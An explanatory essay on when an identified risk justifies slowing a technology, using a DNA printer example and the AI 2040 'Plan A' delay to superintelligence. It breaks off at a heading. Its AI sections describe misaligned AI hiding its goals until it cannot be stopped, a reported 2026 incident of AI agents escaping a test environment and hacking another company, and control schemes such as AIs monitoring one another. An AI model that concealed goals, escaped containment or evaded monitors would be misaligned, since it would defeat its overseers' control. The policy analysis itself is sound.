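# When a specific, identified risk justifies slowing a technology until a known plan can avert it

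## The claim and the terms it depends on

Most technologies develop about as fast as money, skill and demand allow. Sometimes governments, companies or scientists deliberately hold one back by withholding funds, requiring tests before release or forbidding a class of experiment. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of developing or deploying a technology, and a pause is a slowdown in which a defined activity stops completely for a time. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* collects cases ranging from Canada's ban on margarine, in force from 1886 to 1949, to the 1995 protocol against lasers built to blind soldiers. The most ambitious recent proposal concerns artificial intelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

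Some people would slow a technology whenever the possible harm is bad enough, even if nobody can yet say how it would happen. Others would almost never slow one. A common middle position is that slowing a technology is justified when a specific danger is known, a promising plan to avert it needs more time than the normal pace of development would leave, slowing down would provide that time, and the drawbacks of the delay are worth accepting.

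The claim has four conditions. A benchtop DNA printer, a machine that would let a laboratory make DNA to order, illustrates what each one requires.

1. **The risk is identified.** Somebody can describe the route to harm step by step, and others could observe its approach or test for it. Here a buyer prints pieces of a dangerous virus, joins them and grows the result. A risk is hypothetical if people argue that it is possible without knowing the mechanism, the timing or which system would set it off.
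2. **A mitigation plan exists.** A plan consists of named steps, with an estimated duration and chance of success, that would avert or reduce the risk. Software that checks every order against the genes of known pathogens could be the core of one. "More research" could not.
3. **The plan needs time it would not otherwise have.** If the screening software will be ready before the printers, or if more money would make it ready, there is no reason to hold the printers back.
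4. **The slowdown supplies that time at acceptable cost.** A halt that also sends the screening engineers home supplies none. A halt that works still costs every laboratory the use of cheap DNA for as long as it lasts.

### Why the case for delay needs a plan

The second condition separates this position from a general preference for caution. The main argument for it dates from 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned a common argument for progress. *Differential technological development*, an overview of the debate, quotes his summary of that argument: progress has gone together with better lives and a better ability to cope with problems, so more progress should be very valuable. Christiano accepted the history. He agreed that progress mattered more than almost anything else for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but he had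 doubts about its value in the long run.

He argued that the past association arose because better technology in one year makes life better that year and makes further improvement easier the next. But physical limits must eventually bring growth nearly to a stop, and after that people will live equally well whether their ancestors reached the limit early or late. If someone could have replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and the same later events would then have happened a hundred years earlier.

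Christiano argued that humans create nearly everything that could permanently change humanity's prospects, so faster progress also brings dangers closer, at almost the same rate as the means of dealing with them. The long-run outcome then depends on how fast people create problems relative to how fast they solve them.

One reader objected that the timing of some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, doesn't depend on technological progress, and that a more advanced society has a better chance of deflecting an asteroid. Christiano put the chance of such events, including contact with aliens, below 0.01% a year. The reader answered that 0.01% a year comes to about 10% over a thousand years. The arithmetic is correct, but the rate is probably far too high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes threaten humanity's existence with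 a probability below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% over a thousand years, so the objection is valid but changes the argument only slightly.

Christiano's argument applies equally to slowing down. Suppose a government slows all of biology by ten years. The DNA printer and the screening software both arrive ten years later, and the dangerous interval between them is as long as before. People lose ten years of medical progress and are no safer. Delay reduces the danger only if some protective work continues while the dangerous work is delayed, and a mitigation plan identifies that protective work. The argument requires only the work, not a written plan for it, which is why some people defend slowing down without one. But without a plan, it is hard to say how long a delay to ask for or how to tell whether it was long enough.

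### How risk adds up over time

Christiano's conclusion, that a uniform change of pace leaves the total danger about where it was, fits some risks better than others.

A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous situation. A family in a house with faulty wiring runs a small risk of fire every night, so a year there is more dangerous than a month. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, however long the move takes. Similarly, the danger of a heart operation comes from having it, and moving it from May to June does not by itself change how deadly it is. "Step risk" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term; Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls it transition risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.

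Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the technology in question. The heart patient may die of the disease or in an accident before the surgeon is ready. A background risk is usually also a state risk, because "background" describes where a risk comes from, while the other two terms describe how it grows. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to this patient's operation and models the best time to launch.

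The background risk looks larger or smaller depending on whose losses count. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom then thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people already alive, and on that basis the 170,000 deaths each day count heavily against waiting.

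Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the question of pace into mathematics. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly chance, at that level, of an existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Adding up δ over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once, the same sum can run over levels instead of years:

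X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at level A) dA

Speed is in the denominator, so doubling it at every level halves X. Faster progress is therefore safer for a pure state risk, provided that technology eventually becomes safe enough for X to be finite. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary change of pace cannot prevent it.

Step risks arise when each new technology is a one-off experiment with its own chance of disaster. Carrying out the same experiments earlier or later doesn't change the total risk, and only giving up some of them lowers it. Christiano's argument fits this case best.

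Neither result favours delay, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also construct a case that does, in which protection improves with time instead of with technology. The yearly risk is now A × x, where the protective factor x falls as 1/(1+t)² whatever happens to A. If A grows as (1+t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1−k) for k below 1. Slow growth, with k at one quarter, gives a survival probability of about 26%. Raising k to one half cuts it to about 14%, and from k = 1 upwards cumulative risk is infinite and the survival probability is zero. Anyone who proposes a slowdown is in effect claiming that the real situation resembles this one, with some protection that improves independently of the dangerous technology and needs that technology to be delayed until it is ready. The second and third conditions require evidence for this claim.

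Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that the situation is typical. Richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth tends to fund protection. In their revised paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. But their main results concern speeding up everything together. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any across-the-board change of pace. Their work is therefore a strong reason to distrust general slowdowns, but a much weaker reason to oppose slowing a single technology.

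### The presumption in favour of progress

Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress and writes about the history of technology, treats safety as one of the dimensions along which technology improves, like speed, cost and power. Inventors made the railway air brake and the safety match to prevent harm. Drug trials delay new medicines, but Crawford still counts better trials as pharmaceutical progress. He accepts that safety often trades off against other goods, though a new invention can improve several at once. The light bulb, for example, was brighter than the oil lamp and less likely to burn the house down. He also doesn't think a static world is automatically safe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes the same point and adds the fair qualification that the choice is between two sets of risks, either of which may be larger.

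Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophe, but in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) it still favoured "a default presumption that economic and technological development is positive". It built a simple model to see whether advanced AI was an exception.

In June 2024 Crawford debated the matter with Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk. Their exchange, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, compares his movement, progress studies, with effective altruism, which tries to work out by calculation how to do the most good. Crawford called progress fragile, arguing that most inventive periods in history were short and then died out, and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. Christiano had read the record as a thousand years of nearly continuous advance with no sign of stalling. The difference directly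 affects the fourth condition. If Christiano is right, a five-year slowdown loses about five years of progress, but if Crawford is right, the field may not recover its old pace afterward, and the loss would exceed any estimate that counts only the years.

Collier is more worried about new technology than Crawford is, but she gave an example that supports his side. She called the overregulation of nuclear power in the United States a terrible mistake, and traced the public fear behind it to reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons and fallout. She observed that people who raise an alarm about a real risk cannot easily control how strongly others respond. She also thought competent regulators can be good for an industry, and cited aviation as an example.

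Neither of them states the four-part claim explicitly. In the exchange, Crawford advises identifying AI's risks and mitigating them by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. He complains that talk of steering technology "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". He comes closer to the claim in his writing on safety, where he allows that a halt to research can make sense if it is narrow or temporary. His temporary case is a stop that lasts until scientists have worked out safety procedures, as genetic engineers did around their 1975 conference at Asilomar. Such a stop has a known hazard, a goal and an end. His narrow case is a ban on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous, which needs no plan because he thinks the risks are large and the benefits minor. The four conditions therefore describe his temporary case, but he does not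 require every halt to meet them.

### What "slower" can mean

People who want a technology slowed may have different aims. MichaelA (2021) distinguishes the possible aims in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*.

Ordering means that a risky technology arrives after a specific development that makes it safer. A commenter on the essay gave the example of DNA printers arriving after good screening. The date matters only if it changes the order. If screening is equally likely to come first whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty, the extra forty-five years do not reduce the risk, and speeding up screening may be the better policy.

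Gradualness means many small advances instead of a few large jumps. Small advances give people more chances to notice a danger, and more time to work on it once they can see roughly what the technology will look like. The same commenter tentatively suggested gene drives as an example. These are engineered genes that spread through a wild population, and ecologists would want to watch them in the field for a good while. Delay can make progress less gradual. If AI software development pauses while computing power accumulates, the eventual jump may be bigger, a problem known as overhang.

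Distance from now means delaying a technology so that more norms, institutions and research are in place when it arrives, whichever they turn out to be. MichaelA describes this as less targeted than ordering but less brittle, because it does not depend on one particular safeguard working. The AI Futures Project's date of 2040 is mainly of this kind. According to Axios, the project's researchers want the world to be ready when superintelligence comes. The comments also include the example of human germline editing, which alters genes that children inherit, because scientists have asked for time for a society-wide conversation about it.

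The intermediate position depends mostly on the order in which developments happen. A plan names the development that should come first, so completing that development can serve as the resume condition, the observable fact that ends the slowdown. Someone whose real aim is to put the technology further off has no such fact to name and can only set a date.

Differential technological development means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive by advancing protective ones relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The idea appeals to people who doubt that bans last. Sandberg describes Bostrom's conjecture that, unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, and argues that the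 order of arrival can still vary a great deal. For instance, there was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and the opposite order would have spared the Americas terrible epidemics. The protective technology may make a dangerous one safer to use, defend against it or replace it. Developers can often speed it up without slowing anything else, in which case the third condition fails and no slowdown is needed. However, the right order is hard to know in advance. Collier recalled that Bostrom, when he introduced the idea, thought the world might have to build advanced AI faster to protect against self-replicating nanotechnology.

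## Checking that the risk is specific and that the plan is real

The self-replicating nanotechnology that worried Bostrom has still not appeared. Careful people can be wrong about both a danger and its remedy, so anyone judging a proposed slowdown needs a way to test the claims about each before accepting the slowdown's drawbacks.

### Testing the risk

Four questions separate an identified risk from a hypothetical one.

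1. What is the route to harm, link by link?
2. Which capability or event sets it off?
3. What is the evidence: a failure that somebody observed, an experiment, or an argument from known science?
4. What observation would show that the risk is absent?

The steps by which a DNA printer could lead to harm, from purchase to living virus, are already known. The trigger is the sale of a machine that prints long pieces of DNA with few errors, without any check on what buyers print. Some of the evidence is experimental, as virologists have built working poliovirus from DNA made to order. The risk can also be tested by giving skilled teams the printer and a year to copy a harmless virus. If several teams fail, the printer adds little danger at its present quality.

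The hardest question is what would show that the risk is absent. It is probably also the most useful, because the answer suggests how a slowdown could end. If no result could count against the risk, it may still be real, but nobody could tell when to lift the restrictions. A long period without accidents doesn't show that the risk is absent if the trigger hasn't occurred yet.

A risk can be specific before anything has gone wrong. Nobody has built mirror bacteria, which are cells made of mirror-image molecules, but biologists can already explain from known biochemistry why immune systems might miss them. By contrast, it took two crashes to expose the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software.

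People can also discuss a risk for years and leave it vague. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists ways AI could go badly wrong within a few years. One is the use of AI for catastrophic biological harm, which is about as easy to specify as the printer, since testers can measure how much a model helps someone with no training. Another is inequality extreme enough to split people into a permanent underclass and an overclass with most of the resources and political power. Economists can measure inequality, but it is unclear at what level the split would become permanent. So even if this outcome is likely, a slowdown to prevent it would be hard to design because it would have no obvious start or end date.

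### Testing the plan

People use the word "plan" for different things. Sometimes they mean a fix that only needs carrying out, as when good screening software exists and the printer makers just have to install it. Sometimes they mean a research programme with unsolved problems but also with results that outsiders can measure, such as the share of disguised virus genes that the software catches in a blind test. And sometimes they mean the hope that time will help, as in "Give the biosecurity community ten years", which is a hope even if ten years would in fact help.

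Checking a plan means asking how long each step will take, how likely it is to work and what it depends on. Adding people speeds up some steps, but a six-month trial still takes six months. Steps that need access to a system nobody has built yet complicate the case for delay, because delaying the system delays them too.

Take an invented plan for the printer, with three steps that have to happen in order:

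- Programmers write the screening software. This takes 4 months, has a 0.9 chance of working, and goes faster with more programmers.
- Laboratories try the software on real orders. This takes 6 months, with a chance of 0.9, and needs calendar time because unusual orders have to turn up.
- Engineers build the software into the printer so that buyers can't remove it. This takes 8 months, with a chance of 0.8, and needs a prototype of the printer.

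The durations add up to 18 months. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps worked, the chance that all three steps work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65%. So a plan can fail about one time in three even when each step is likely to succeed. Ten steps with a 0.9 chance each would all succeed only about 35% of the time.

If the manufacturer finishes a prototype in month 8 and starts selling printers in month 12, the plan will finish six months too late. More staff would not shorten the trial, but doubling the number of programmers might halve the time needed for the software. That would bring the finish forward to month 16 without depriving any laboratory of a printer.

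A government could close the remaining gap by barring sales for a few months while the manufacturer builds its prototype on schedule. Delaying the whole project works much less well. With the original staff and a six-month delay to everything, the prototype arrives in month 14, sales begin in month 18 and the engineers finish in month 22, so the protection is still four months late. A longer delay wouldn't help, because sales would still begin four months after the prototype arrives and the engineers need eight months with it.

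None of this changes the plan's 65% chance of success. Extra time improves the odds only if somebody uses it, for example to retry a failed step. If a second attempt at building in the software were as likely to succeed as the first, it would raise that step's chance to 0.96 and the whole plan's to about 78%, but the plan might then take 26 months. Two teams working on different designs at once could reach the same 78% by month 18. Both figures assume, optimistically, that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

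### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the proposed delay to superintelligence year by year. It assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. It presents its preferred course, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the timeline. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training of AI models stops, though companies may keep running their existing models. By the end of that year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the computing power used for AI. Research restarts in 2030, in public view and at a controlled pace. In 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable. They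 resume development towards superintelligence in 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and formerly of OpenAI, explained the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI does the research that improves AI. He also wants companies to publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. He wants governments to be able to undo the progress made under the deal, so China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down.

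The slowdown is unusual because the authors expect economic output to roughly double every year during it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

### Are Plan A's risks specific?

Kokotajlo names five dangers, in rising order of concern: misuse by weak groups, the loss of nearly all jobs, a world war, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the loss of human control over AI.

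Misuse is the easiest risk to make specific, at least for biological weapons, the only kind of misuse he doesn't expect to be mostly manageable. Job losses would show up in employment figures. It is clear how the war could start, with one country attacking because it fears that its rival will reach superintelligence first. But the evidence is mostly historical analogy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would rule the risk out. The concentration of power is only partly testable. Outsiders with access to the training records could look for evidence that a company has trained its AI to favour the company's interests, but it is much harder to test whether the public would lose all influence once AI did the work.

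Most of the case for delay depends on loss of control. In this scenario, companies first automate AI research completely, which Kokotajlo thinks is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2028. AI then improves faster than people can understand it, and systems with unwanted goals conceal them until nobody can stop them. The trigger, full automation of AI research, is clear, and companies and outsiders can watch for it. Part of the evidence is a real failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo sees this as several known behaviours coming together in one real event. It is good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the systems they have, but much weaker evidence that later systems would take over the world, a claim that still depends on argument.

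Kokotajlo says some catastrophic faults might be impossible to test for, because a capable system that knew it was misaligned could hide the fact. That is a reason for alarm, but it also means a clean test result would not reassure him much, and a sceptic could fairly ask what would show that the risk is absent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts the last step in the route altogether. He sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence and people, like himself, who don't.

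The path to loss of control is therefore specific at the start and partly hypothetical at the end. That is enough to justify watching for the trigger and preparing a response, but it is a weaker basis for saying how long a delay should last.

### Which steps avert a risk?

Some parts of Plan A would make people safer, while others only create or guard the time.

| Step | What it does | What it depends on |
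|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and inspect data centres | Makes the slowdown enforceable | Monitoring devices that need a year or two of development |
| Stop training, then limit the pace of progress | Buys time | The deal lasting |
| Publish how companies train their models | Exposes hidden loyalties and helps safety researchers | Regulators acting on what they find |
| Let other companies and countries catch up | Spreads power | Slow, public research |
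| Put data centres within a rival's reach | Discourages cheating | A credible threat to destroy them |
| Confine expert-level AI to guarded data centres | Prevents loss of control at that level | Constant attempts to break the defences |
| Use expert-level AI for alignment research | Would prevent loss of control at higher levels | AI that nobody has built yet |
| Pay every citizen a dividend | Replaces lost wages | Very fast economic growth |

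Alignment means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend, and the purpose of the delay is to give researchers time to achieve it. In the plan 80,000 Hours sets out, developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another and teams of attackers looking for weaknesses. They then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a model) to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then do alignment research. The last stage is to develop systems that people can properly understand or even prove safe.

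Of these measures, the controls are closest to a fix, because attackers can try to break them and count how often they succeed. Making expert-level AI honest is a research programme, and provable safety is closer to a hope. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, mentions proofs of alignment only as the best case.

Estimates of the time needed are just as uneven. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short, and that a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He finds a few years plausible with a billion honest AIs doing the research and thinking at a hundred times human speed. So the crucial step needs a system that doesn't exist yet, just as the engineers in the printer example need a prototype. Plan A therefore lets AI advance to expert level before stopping it, since a complete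 halt today would also delay the AIs Kokotajlo is counting on.

One of the main disagreements about the plan is whether those researchers would be useful. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and then to continue when the honest conclusion would be to back off. He would prefer to shut frontier development down. If he is right, the alignment step could produce false confidence, which extra years would not fix.

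A plan also depends on whether anyone would do the work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which is very favourable overall, criticises the plan for giving too little attention to incentives for safety research, even though it can succeed only if alignment is solved. This criticism comes near the end of a list of problems but deserves more weight, because Christiano's objection to delay applies if the protective work stays underfunded.

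### How likely the authors think it is

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Other figures from the same team differ. Hamamoto, citing a supplement to the scenario, reports that five of the authors gave estimates from 3% to 15% for the chance that the plan is adopted. He also reports that one of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if Plan A is attempted, against 25% in an unrestrained race. That leaves a 28% chance of takeover, nearly double Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe. Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is much better than racing, but not at all confident in the exact numbers. Lawfare notes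 that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. These figures are informed guesses, so the difference between 15% and 28% is not reliable.

A legislator deciding whether to support the deal mainly needs to know how likely it is to work if governments sign it. A foundation deciding where to spend its money also needs to know how likely governments are to sign. Combining the interview's figures gives a 4–17% chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe.

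When Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, read the scenario, he first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. Mowshowitz records that he then decided this was because the problem is very hard, not because the plan is flawed. A reader can estimate how likely the plan is to fail by multiplying the chances of each step, but a plan that will probably fail can still be the best one available. The reader does need to know which events the authors expect and which they only hope for. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, complained that the scenario makes this hard to tell. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts.

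### The steps that critics doubt

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A creates an overhang by holding back software while the world keeps adding chips. He estimates that computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than it would have without the deal, so a process that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

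The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to solve this problem. If the deal fails, the two countries destroy the new chips and return to roughly where they started. Davidson doubts that they would detect cheating and act on it within days, and he doubts even more that they would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects the other to fire back if it fires first. Here the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheating rival's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. By the late 2030s it would also lose its chip factories and robots, and with them most of its economy.

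The two sides largely agree on what has to be true for the plan to work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports Larsen's view that building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the chips are doing, and the threat to destroy the chips is reliable. Davidson accepts the plan's basic logic but mainly disputes that the threat is reliable. He would rather begin by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments would find it far easier to add chips later than to destroy them. He admits that AI produced this way might be harder to align, and he isn't sure which approach is safer.

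The plan also has a gap in how the countries would make decisions. In the scenario's 2031, Chinese regulators want to allow AI that keeps learning after its release, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements normally include rules for settling disputes, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without them. A member of the scenario's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and that they would gladly adopt a better design. That is a reasonable argument for preferring the plan to doing nothing, but deciding which research to ban is one of the plan's steps, and nobody can put a sensible probability on that step without knowing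 how the countries would decide.

The same critic doubts that China would want the deal, since it trails the United States in AI by only about eight months and leads in many other industries. The author conceded that this would weaken the argument but added that a narrower lead would give the United States more reason to sign.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader questioned whether regulators could slow software progress at all. He imagined an American agency with 200 employees trying to work out whether an Indian company's vaguely described training method had made its model more dangerous, while other companies copied it. He guessed that such regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most. He had more faith in controlling chips and factories, and suggested dismantling the chip industry. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan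 A or better, but worried that it would give a secret project with 100,000 chips a much larger advantage. Another reader reported that Romeo Dean, also an author, had conceded that slowing software would depend mainly on regulation, because openness alone would not be enough.

Two smaller objections concern whether governments could correct mistakes. A comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* favours policies that people can amend later, so it objects to publishing all research, which nobody can take back once others have read it. *Plan A by AI 2040* finds the plan overconfident about one of its backup measures, making deals with misaligned AIs in 2035, because it is unclear why such AIs would keep their word.

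### A playbook instead of a plan

Before Plan A appeared, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that AI risk doesn't call for a plan of this kind. He thinks a plan suits a case where failure is nearly certain unless several things go right, such as starting a company. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further effort, though not a good enough one, so he prefers a playbook, a collection of measures that each help somewhat even if people neglect the others.

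He puts these measures into four groups. Alignment research might need only modest progress if the first human-level systems are easy to align. Standards and monitoring could stop companies from releasing or greatly enlarging a dangerous system until they had shown it to be safe. A successful, careful AI company could pay for safety research and set an example, although he calls this the trickiest of the four because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether to trust its leaders. He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and holds significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Better information security could make stealing a powerful model slow and difficult, even for a government, and delaying a thief by a few months might make a large difference.

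Suppose a playbook has four measures that each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. Together they leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41% of the original risk. If one fails completely, about 51% remains, so the other three still remove almost half the risk. If one step of the printer plan fails, the buyers get an unprotected printer. The numbers are invented, and real measures overlap, but the example shows why someone with a playbook worries less about any single weak point.

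This disagreement is mainly about whether partial efforts produce partial safety, rather than how bad the starting odds are. Karnofsky's "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover is compatible with the 25% that Lifland gives for a race. Kokotajlo expects the faults that matter most to stay hidden until it is too late, in which case a squishy standard might catch only the failures that people could have survived. Karnofsky expects even weak rules to change what companies do, and governments to copy and strengthen the ones that work. He also hopes that interpretability researchers will catch a model that has learned to look well behaved while watching for chances to misbehave, which would make the risk much more specific.

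A playbook can justify some slowdowns. Under Karnofsky's example of a standard, a company whose AI seems able to copy itself and survive without human help must stop deployment and any large increase in scale until it has strong assurances about security and alignment. This pause is conditional, since it starts with a danger sign and ends once protections are in place. A ten-year delay is harder to defend on this basis, because nothing in the playbook takes ten years.

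Plan A may also be less fragile than its many steps suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, says that verification and openness alone would achieve a good deal, and that a poor version of the deal could grow into a better one. But Davidson's argument suggests that half the plan could be more dangerous than none of it if governments adopted the part that multiplies the world's chips and then lost the will to destroy them. The extra chips add little danger if you already expect a runaway intelligence explosion to kill everyone, since they would only make it faster, but they add a great deal if you think a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion.

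## Why responses to hypothetical risks are hard to design

Critics of Plan A can argue about its steps because the danger has a trigger that people can watch for. They have much less to assess when a risk is hypothetical. Designing a response to such a risk raises four problems, each with a different cause.

Nobody knows which system will turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a legislator in 1990 had heard that people would one day make viruses to order. She couldn't have required screening software for DNA printers, because nobody had invented them, and the danger might have come instead from companies that mail DNA to their customers.

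No one can test a proposed fix either. Without a printer, programmers can only argue about whether their screening software would work, and a mistaken argument may go uncorrected for years.

Effort may also go to the wrong threat. The British government wrote its 2011 pandemic strategy for influenza, but the pandemic that arrived nine years later was caused by a coronavirus. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

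Finally, rules may not fit a technology that develops differently from what people expected. If the legislator bans mailing virus samples, her law won't cover a laboratory that emails a genetic sequence to a colleague who can make the virus from it.

### When work on a risk is worth most

The danger of working on the wrong threat is one of five considerations in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), which examines whether an hour's work on a distant danger is worth more now or later. One consideration favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early, though each of the four applies to a different kind of work.

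The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Ord calls this nearsightedness and gives it as the reason to wait. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and may then learn that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Other things being equal, research on a specific danger is therefore worth more when the danger is close.

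Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they aren't. A movement that trains specialists for one risk when it needs people who could work on several loses more the longer it continues, so research that compares risks is worth funding early.

Self-improvement is work that makes a person or an organisation permanently more capable. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord includes political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse, but only if the gain lasts and takes little to maintain. This is a reason to train people and build sound institutions well before the danger arrives.

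Growth increases the amount of work people can do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase future work much more, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruiting slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

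Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Even with more builders, the tenth floor of a skyscraper can't be started before the ninth. If research on a risk has many such stages, it has to begin early. Ord was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

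In 2014 Ord thought AI was far enough away for nearsightedness to matter most. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left about 25 to 35 years. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses. He made exceptions for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that attracts academics and donors to the subject.

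The same reasoning leads to different conclusions when less time is left. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as Plan A assumes, waiting to understand the risk better would help little, and any multi-stage research should already have started.

Ord was writing about when to work on a risk, but his analysis also bears on when to slow a technology down. A delay provides the years needed for a long sequence of research. It helps much less with nearsightedness, because people see a danger more clearly as the technology gets closer, and a delay postpones its arrival.

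### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a clearer view can also make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

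Responses to hypothetical risks are hard to design because people learn about a technology's harms as it becomes harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still easy to change, but that its effects appear only as people build it into products, sell it widely and come to depend on it. Each of those steps also makes it harder to change. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's description of a mature technology as "part of the whole economics and social fabric".

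If only ten laboratories own DNA printers, the manufacturer can recall every machine in a week, but it will have to justify the recall to the owners before anyone has been hurt. Once ten thousand laboratories and hospitals own one, an accident may show what was wrong with the design, but a recall would then interrupt patients' treatment.

Slowing a technology early prolongs the period when it is easy to control. But if people can learn about its harms only by using it, the slowdown also delays that learning. This dilemma is therefore most severe for hypothetical risks. It mostly doesn't apply to mirror bacteria, because biologists can already describe the danger.

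Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma without reading what he proposed to do about it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society doesn't depend on one, and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. He preferred decisions that people could correct later. A system of many small units leaves more choices than one with a few very large units that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that even early in a technology's development, people can avoid big mistakes by drawing on what they know about similar technologies.

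This advice is useful to someone who can't yet describe the harm, because it makes mistakes less damaging. But it doesn't specify which technology to slow, or for how long.

### Belrose's argument and the replies

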